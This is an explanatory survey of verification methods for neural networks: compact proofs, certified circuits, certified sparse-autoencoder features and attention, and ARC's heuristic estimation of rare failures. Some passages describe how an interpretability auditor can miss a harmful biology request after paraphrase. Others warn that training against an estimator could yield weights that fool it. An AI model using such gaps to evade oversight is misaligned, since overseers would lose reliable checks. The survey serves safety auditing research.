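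Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a separate value for each of the 64 logits on each of the 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof assumes the division into tables and leaves only the tables' contents unspecified. The three large tables and the two small ones for position together have 12,800 entries, close to 2^14.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation suggestive, and it comes mainly from the large steps from brute force to the cubic proof and from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic ones. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, those with the fewest unexplained dimensions are no shorter than the others.

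Shorter proofs also tend to give worse bounds, which seems to count against the idea that understanding helps. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of a model usually loses some detail. When they compared models under the same type of proof, the bound was tighter for models whose rank-one approximation was more faithful to the attention table. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, faithfulness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

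### How small errors add up

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. It looks like noise and does little harm in practice, because many small errors cancel. A proof can use that cancellation only if it shows why the errors cancel. Otherwise it has to assume that every error is as harmful as possible.

The attention table A is a product of four matrices. To bound the error in such a product with little computation, the program uses the largest difference between two entries in the same row, since attention depends only on differences between scores. For a product of two matrices X and Y, the difference in row i is at most Σ_j |X_ij| r_j, where r_j is the largest difference within row j of Y. This avoids multiplying the matrices, but the absolute values discard the signs, so the bound can be too large. For example, if the row of X is (1, −1) and both rows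 of Y are (0, 3), the true product is (0, 0), with a difference of 0, but the formula gives 3 + 3 = 6.

Each further multiplication can increase the overestimate. In an example from Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk on the work, the exact difference is about 1.8. Applying the formula to part of the product gives about 5.7, and applying it to one matrix after another gives about 97, about 54 times the exact value. If each of the three multiplications overstates the difference by the same factor, that factor is about 3.8, and ten multiplications would overstate the difference by a factor of roughly 600,000.

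An error bound that large makes the accuracy guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but the resulting bound would no longer be guaranteed.

### Proofs for group operations and modular addition

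Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations from earlier research. Their models learned to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and name the result of combining them. One explanation, by Stander and colleagues, was that each neuron responds almost identically to all rearrangements within certain sets, called cosets.

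Wu and colleagues found more structure. Groups of neurons correspond to small sets of vectors that the rearrangements permute, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In a model that followed this pattern exactly, the logits would have the same symmetry as the task, and one run would settle whether all 14,400 pairs of inputs come out right. Real models follow it only approximately, so the researchers wrote a verification tool, meaning software that computes guaranteed bounds over a whole set of inputs. It works in four steps:

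1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised model.
2. It computes a lower bound on the idealised model's margin, which is the lead of the correct answer's logit over the next highest.
3. It computes an upper bound on how far the real model's logits could reduce that lead.
4. It certifies the inputs for which the margin is larger.

If the margin is 10 and could shrink by at most 8, the real model must be right. If the margin could shrink by as much as 12, the tool counts the input as an error. The explanation is a certificate, meaning data that let a checker confirm a bound with less work than it took to find the bound. The checker does not have to trust whoever supplied the explanation, because a false one cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy.

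Across 100 models, the new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% in about a third of the time brute force took. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every model. The new explanation's bounds were near 100% for roughly half the models and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the models and found that 45 departed from the proposed structure. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

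Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, turned to the feed-forward step, which the models that find the largest number lack. Their model adds two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder after division by 59. Its 512 neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in a group acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the integral

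∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so at a distance δ from the point that sets a rectangle's height, the curve and the rectangle differ by at most 2δ. The researchers added up these limits over the neurons to get one error bound that covers every a, b and c, without running the model on any of them.

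The bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to calculate by how much. They bounded only the error of the approximation, not the share of sums that the model gets right. The formula based on the main frequencies accounted for only 86% of the variation in the logits. The researchers traced the discrepancy to weaker components at twice each frequency, which help when the main mechanism gives a weak signal.

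### Proof length as a measure of understanding

A convincing explanation of a network can still be wrong or incomplete, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They judged compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi had also worked on the proofs for group operations.

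The results on group operations support this view. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by changing parts of a model and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a model that the coset explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction as before. The proofs were a stricter test. All 100 models had the properties that earlier researchers had described, and only the failure to prove a bound for some of them showed that the new explanation did not fit those models.

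A good explanation may yield no useful worst-case bound, and Wu and colleagues accept this objection. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't think a poor bound is strong evidence against it. The coset explanation's observations about the neurons are correct, but it still scores 0%. The researchers acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

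The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The mean+diff trick doubled a bound without changing the model, the number of unexplained dimensions or the compute required (to the nearest power of two). A researcher who understood the weights equally well but missed the trick would have scored half as much. Proof length is therefore better for confirming that an explanation is nearly complete than for ranking incomplete ones.

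All three studies used single-layer models and tasks with exactly defined correct answers. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for larger models. They say this depends largely on whether researchers can faithfully understand such models. One unsolved problem listed in the Topos Institute slides is that errors grow exponentially with the number of layers.

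## Certifying circuits and feature dictionaries over many inputs at once

Compact proofs cover a model's whole input distribution, but so far only for single-layer models. Most verification tools guarantee something about a small neighbourhood of one input, which is easier. In 2026 several groups applied the same methods to explanations of models, to check whether a circuit, a dictionary of features or an observation about attention still holds when the input changes slightly.

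### How a verification tool propagates bounds

A verification tool starts from a set of inputs, such as all images in which every pixel is within 0.01 of its value in a given image. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, its value lies between 0 − 6 = −6 and 2 − 3 = −1. The tool uses these ranges to compute the next layer's ranges in the same way. As with compact proofs, bounds that are too wide may fail to prove a true claim, but they cannot prove a false one.

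Intervals become too wide because they discard how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic keeps only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, so it returns a range of −1 to 1 for the output.

Tools in the CROWN family reduce this slack by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2, which halves the range. The tool can then split the problem at x = 0. Both neurons are 0 when x is negative, and both equal x and cancel when x is positive, so the bound becomes exactly 0. Splitting gives exact answers given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every neuron the tool splits.

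Deliberately discarding a dependency can still be worthwhile, as it was in the sub-cubic proofs, because computing a bound then takes less compute. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, do this for models that add up the outputs of several small networks. They allow a shared input to take a different value in each network, so that the tool can bound each network separately.

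### Comparing a circuit with the whole model

Researchers usually find a circuit by removing parts of a network and checking on a few inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this check to every input in a continuous region. They build a doubled network in which one half is the full model and the other keeps only the circuit, with every other component set to zero. Both halves receive the same input, and the tool α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between their outputs. This is a larger version of the ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) problem, since the two halves perform many of the same computations.

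The search starts with the whole model and tries to remove one component at a time, beginning with the last layers. It removes a component only if the tool proves that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's. For image classifiers, this output is the logit of the correct class. Hadad and colleagues compared these certified circuits with circuits that the same search found by testing only a few sample images. The table shows how many of the circuits found by testing samples stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

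| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled / certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

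All the certified circuits pass, because the search only makes removals it can certify. Each guarantee covers small neighbourhoods of three images, which for the classifiers all come from the same class. The guarantee applies to the whole network, from pixels to output, assuming the removed components are zero. The networks are small, and the one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a certified circuit could also pick a different class from the model, because the test allowed the winning class's logit to differ by up to 2 and ignored the logits of the other classes. When the researchers instead required the MNIST circuits to keep at least half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

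A larger region makes the guarantee stronger but the explanation worse. When the researchers let each MNIST pixel change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it explained very little about the network.

Setting the removed components to zero is arbitrary, since the model may never produce those values. In a second test, Hadad and colleagues held the circuit's input fixed and let the removed components take any values they have in the full model on nearby inputs. Of the circuits found by setting these components to zero or to their average values, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the network. The certified circuits were about as large as these, but on CIFAR-10 every method kept roughly 65 of the 72 filters. The CIFAR-10 pass rates exclude the 31% of checks that ran out of time.

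### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but a circuit can be "minimal" in several ways. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that reads two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

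- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The full set of six qualifies, because the network needs its first component, even though the 0 is useless.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. The circuit {x₂, x₁, x₁} qualifies, although one could remove both copies of x₁ together.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it, as with {x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂}.
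- It is cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit works. Here that is {x₂}.

If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, then removing components one at a time always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the tool certifies both tests at once, the region for the removed components includes the region for the inputs, and any combination of activations from different inputs counts as possible. The last requirement is strict because activations in a real network all come from the same input.

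To find the smallest faithful circuit, the researchers look for "blocking sets", which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. No faithful circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest selection of components that includes at least one from each blocking set. In some runs on MNIST, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

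### Features under paraphrase

An auditor who relies on features from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder needs them to stay the same when a user rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, using replacement networks for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. They reworded sentences at three levels. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced every content word before the word under study, and a major change had a language model rephrase the sentence.

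For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations at the word under study in all the reworded versions. The ranges of these activations across the versions defined a box. An attack then searched the box for the point that replaced as many of the 20 strongest features as possible. Averaged over layers, roughly 11 to 18 of the original features stayed among the strongest 20 in the boxes for minor changes, and roughly 5 to 14 did in the boxes for major changes, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder did worst, keeping only about 2 of the 20 under major changes in its weakest layer.

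One example used a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Synonym swaps such as "somebody" for "someone" defined a box, and the attack found a point in it where all four dropped out of the top eight. An auditor looking for biological features would have missed the request.

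These results probably overstate how much real paraphrases change the features. A point in the box can combine the highest value of one activation with the lowest value of another, even if no sentence produces both. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries, so most of the box may be far from anything the model computes on real text.

### Certified faithfulness of replacement networks

A replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable, so stability is not enough. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the replacement network's error, which is the largest difference, in any entry and anywhere in the box, between its output and the values it should reproduce. The verification tool CORA gives an upper bound on this error, and an attack gives a lower bound.

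For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the certified error was typically below 1 in layer 1 and grew in later layers. The error that the attack found also grew, so the increase is not only due to loose bounds. GPT-2's transcoders generally had larger errors, as expected, because they have to reproduce a computation rather than copy their input. The sparse autoencoders for the other four models also became less faithful in later layers.

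The tool performed worse on major changes than on minor ones. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median worst-case error was between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor changes and between 0.19 and 1.9 for major changes. For 131,037 of the 131,072 features, the tool could not determine whether the feature would be active under major changes.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the certified bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The bound was still large, with a median of about 50, although no activation in the median box varied by more than 0.69 from the center. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. In boxes with a radius of only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

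Even after retraining, the tool could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. To prove this for a feature, it computes the range of every feature and checks that fewer than 20 others could reach that feature's lowest value. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. When the model computes something different, a faithful replacement network should show different features. This can explain only part of the result, because the prediction stayed the same on the other 79%. The true number of stable features could also be higher than the tool could prove.

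Each of these guarantees covers one layer at one word. The researchers built the boxes from paraphrases they had run, because bounds propagated from the prompt through the earlier layers often become too wide to be useful. A paraphrase they did not run could therefore produce activations outside the box. They propose linking the layers by proving that everything one layer can output fits inside the next layer's box, but the current boxes for layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small. The guarantees also do not cover concepts that the replacement network has no feature for.

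### Certified attention patterns

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention in the model itself, so it does not need a replacement network. Its method can prove statements about which tokens an attention head attends to most, whether a chosen group of tokens receives at least a certain share of the attention, or how widely the head spreads its attention.

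The proofs use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weight on the first token lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and on the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3. The first weight therefore exceeds the second by at least 0.2.

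Zhang and colleagues applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), both of which earlier research had identified as detecting repeated tokens. They used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice, and allowed every entry of every token's vector to change by up to 0.0005. They certified that head 0.10's top attention target stays the same in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. Even without these changes, head 0.1 attended to the expected token in only 36 of the sentences, which already suggested that it was less reliable.

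The guarantee for these heads covers only attention in the first layer. It requires no assumption about later layers, because they cannot affect the first, but it does not show what the model will output. It also covers only tiny changes. The researchers estimate that even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee does not cover replacing a single word.

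For deeper layers, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation. A strict bound on the approximation error is available, but the reported results use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which supports the estimate without proving it. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks failed to find a counterexample in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may also be stable.

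### Circuits that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), the researcher changes the model to make exact proofs possible. A solver, which is a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample, checks four properties of a circuit:

1. It makes the same decision as a simple symbolic program on every input in a fixed list.
2. Its decision does not depend on details that are irrelevant to the task.
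3. Each of its connections matters, in that removing it changes the decision on at least one input.
4. Its decision survives any small change to the final residual stream.

The first tests used a model with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. The model had to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation in one task, and the right closing bracket in the other. The solver verified all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. These guarantees hold for every possible input to each task, but they apply only to the circuit, in which the contributions of all deleted connections are set to zero.

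Somani then built a model the size of GPT-2 small. He changed its attention and activation functions to ones easier to express in logic, removed its normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads with short symbolic programs. In the smaller model, ordinary retraining after such a replacement had restored the right answers by routing information around the program. For the larger model, he therefore trained only the parameters that carry the program's output and froze the rest.

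The resulting quotation circuit has three connections, and the solver verified all four properties on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. For the fourth property, the decision holds as long as no entry of the final residual stream changes by more than m/L, where m is the chosen token's lead over the other in logits and L is the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding weights. For example, with m = 3 and L = 150, the limit would be 0.02. The lowest limit among the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

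Running the circuit 1,280 times would also show whether it matches the symbolic program on a fixed list of prompts, apart from rounding errors. The solver mainly adds a guarantee about continuous changes to the final residual stream. The proofs compare only the two quotation marks, so the circuit might score a third token higher than either. They also cover only the circuit, and other routes through the complete model could still affect the answer. Somani reports a counterexample outside the list and makes no claim about the unmodified model. For the bracket task, which calls for nearly the same algorithm, the only exact circuit he found in the larger model used all 144 attention heads.

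## Estimating rare failures from the weights without a proof

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst way small errors could add up, which makes its bounds useless over many layers. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) give up the guarantee of a proof and instead compute a best guess from the weights, assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation. They call the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic argument, and they hope to use it to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests.

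### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explain the idea with an example from number theory. A random whole number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If the two events were independent, the probability would be 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This estimate can be corrected. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

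The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It predicts just as many pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

A heuristic argument is much easier to find than a proof because it accounts only for the relations someone has noticed, while a proof has to rule out every relation that could change the answer. However, a later argument can overturn a heuristic argument. Unlike a sample average, a heuristic argument gives a reason for the result and doesn't assume that untested cases resemble the tested ones. But a sample average comes with a margin of error, and a heuristic argument has nothing comparable for relations that nobody has noticed. For example, the argument about x and x + 1 assigns a probability of 1 to the false conclusion that there are infinitely many pairs.

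Christiano and colleagues would like a program that takes any quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They list six properties the program should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no program that has them all. Even a good program's estimate would sometimes become less accurate after it received a valid argument.

### One step through a network

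Suppose a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. ReLU sets the negative half of the inputs to zero, and the positive half averages about 0.80s. The neuron's mean output is therefore s/√(2π), or about 0.40s.

Now suppose two neurons have the same two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (0.6, 0.8). Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, s is 1 for both neurons, and each has a mean output of about 0.40. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU.

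If the two neurons were independent, the mean output of the next neuron would be about 0.28. But both neurons read x₁, so their inputs have a correlation of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. For a correlation of ρ, the true mean is 0.28 × √(1 − ρ), or about 0.18 here. The presumption of independence gave an estimate 58% too high, even though both first-layer estimates were right. If both neurons had weights (1, 0), their outputs would always cancel and the true mean would be 0.

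Someone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate from 0.28 to 0.18 without running the network.

### Rare outputs in language models

Wu and Hilton measured the probabilities of rare tokens with billions of runs, then used these measurements to test estimation methods that use far fewer runs. They chose 256 tokens for each of eight kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to work.

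Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the output more common than it is under the original distribution p. To correct for the change, each input x that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, suppose the output appears exactly when the input contains a trigger token, which happens in one in a million inputs from p. If half the inputs from q contain the trigger, each success counts as two in a million. About half the samples succeed, so the average is about one in a million, and a thousand samples are enough for a good estimate. The trigger is hard to find, however. Wu and Hilton searched for triggers using gradients, either treating each token position separately or changing one token at a time in the context of the others.

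Two other methods extrapolate from activations. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and assumes the two are independent. It can then pair every part along that direction with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

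Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that changes tokens in context worked better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output bits as random gives a probability of 2^−256 for that output.

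The ranking also depended on how they scored the methods. Their score was undefined for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

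Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the activations pass a threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher one, and so on, the probability of passing six thresholds is one in a million. After each threshold, the method discards the activations that failed and makes new ones by slightly altering those that passed. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily. That weighting would suit a safety audit, where an overestimate wastes investigators' time but an underestimate may let a dangerous model through.

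The new method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some of these to the distribution from which the method samples activations. That distribution treats the coordinates as independent, and it did not match the real activations in the tails.

Other work from 2026 estimates the probability of harmful answers rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model to make it unsafe, draws 1,000 answers per query from the steered version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling towards partial answers whose internal representations suggest a failure is more likely. Both methods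 need fewer samples than plain sampling, but they still have to generate some harmful answers.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently aims to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling can, by reasoning from its weights. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, given an explanation of the network's structure that is no longer than roughly its list of weights. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, so sampling it directly would take about 10^18 runs. An explanation that identified the three conditions could allow them to be estimated separately, which would take about 3 million runs.

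The first results in 2025 concerned mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a space lies inside several randomly chosen half-spaces at once. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues then turned to neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists only of feed-forward layers. They took untrained MLPs with random weights and estimated each network's mean output over normally distributed inputs.

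Their algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and computes an approximate distribution of activations for each layer in turn, describing each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The higher orders matter because activations are not exactly normal. In the two-neuron example, an estimator that treated the difference between the outputs as normal would give 0.33 instead of 0.28, even if the neurons were independent.

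Tracking every relation between neurons would take far too much computation, but in a wide random network most of these relations are weak. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width, or about 1/16 for a width of 256. If two ReLU neurons have inputs with variance 1 and covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of c/4 + 0.08c² plus smaller terms, so the terms after c/4 hardly matter when c is small. They do matter for a neuron's own variance, so the algorithm calculates that separately. When the researchers removed this separate calculation and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

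For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while the best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

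The researchers also estimated the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3. They compared their algorithm with drawing 5,695 samples, which takes about the same amount of computation. Sampling that many times is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

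These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so the advantage in practice is smaller.

A more serious limitation is that the networks are untrained. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Even tiny trained networks can be difficult. ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" to match sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models.

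### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator can only account for structure that exists, so ARC relies on the belief that when a network does something extremely unlikely to happen by chance, its weights contain a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation.

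Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this belief into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible Boolean circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a circuit that behaves randomly each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none does is about 10^−445. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

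The conjecture is that an efficient checking program exists which reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The program may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property, so accepted advice is weaker than a proof. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true claim of the form "no input makes this circuit output 1" would then have a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt.

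If the conjecture is false, some circuits have astonishing properties without a short explanation that anyone could check, and the same might be true of trained networks. Neyman writes that ARC might then stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it would guarantee only that the advice exists. ARC also needs a way to find the advice, and hopes that an algorithm running alongside training could do so using about as much compute as the training itself.

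The conjecture remains open, and Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. According to Neyman, in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, it was obvious from looking at a circuit why it had the property. This is weak evidence about large circuits, whose structure could be much harder to see.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Such a version needs random networks to behave like random functions, so that a strange property is unlikely to arise by chance. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that a deep random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if its activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 over standard normal inputs. ReLU averages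 0.40, so it meets this condition only after 0.40 is subtracted from it.

### Correlations that nobody has noticed

A missed correlation could hide the failure an auditor is looking for. In the example with three conditions, the estimate was 10^−18. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Testing could reveal this error, since 3 million random inputs would produce about three catastrophes. But if the true probability were one in a billion, the same test would almost certainly find none.

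A poor explanation can only weaken a compact proof, but it can make a heuristic estimate far too low without warning. The danger increases if developers train a model to reduce the estimate, as ARC hopes they will, because training might produce weights for which the estimate is too low instead of weights that are safe.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replies that an estimator should never assume that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has, and that it should break the model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire". If the pieces turn out to be related, the no-coincidence principle implies that some argument would correct the estimate. The finished weights may not reveal that argument, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore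 plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

This reply depends on methods that do not exist yet. By the post's own account, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The reply also offers little to an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. A high estimate gives such an auditor good reason to investigate, but a low one cannot be used as an upper bound on the failure rate.

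## Why internal methods struggle with large models and hard tasks

Guarantees about small models are hard to extend to large ones. An exact answer can take too much computation, people may be unable to state what they want to check, and someone may have hidden the behaviour on purpose. Researchers have proved theorems about computation and concealment, and competitions have measured what verification tools can do, but most claims about future models and harder tasks are still conjecture.

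### The cost of an exact answer

Splitting a problem into cases to get an exact answer can take exponential time. This is probably unavoidable for some networks, because verification is at least as hard as satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can quickly find one that makes the formula true in every case where one exists.

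*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns SAT formulas into ReLU networks. One way to do this is to make each variable an input between 0 and 1. For the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", a neuron computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for such inputs it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could also bring it to 1, even if the formula can't be satisfied, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This sum is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.

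Proving that no input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 is then the same as proving that the formula has no solution. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but a network with only a few hundred hidden neurons can encode it. A tool that could verify every ReLU network quickly would also solve every SAT problem quickly, which is why verification is NP-hard.

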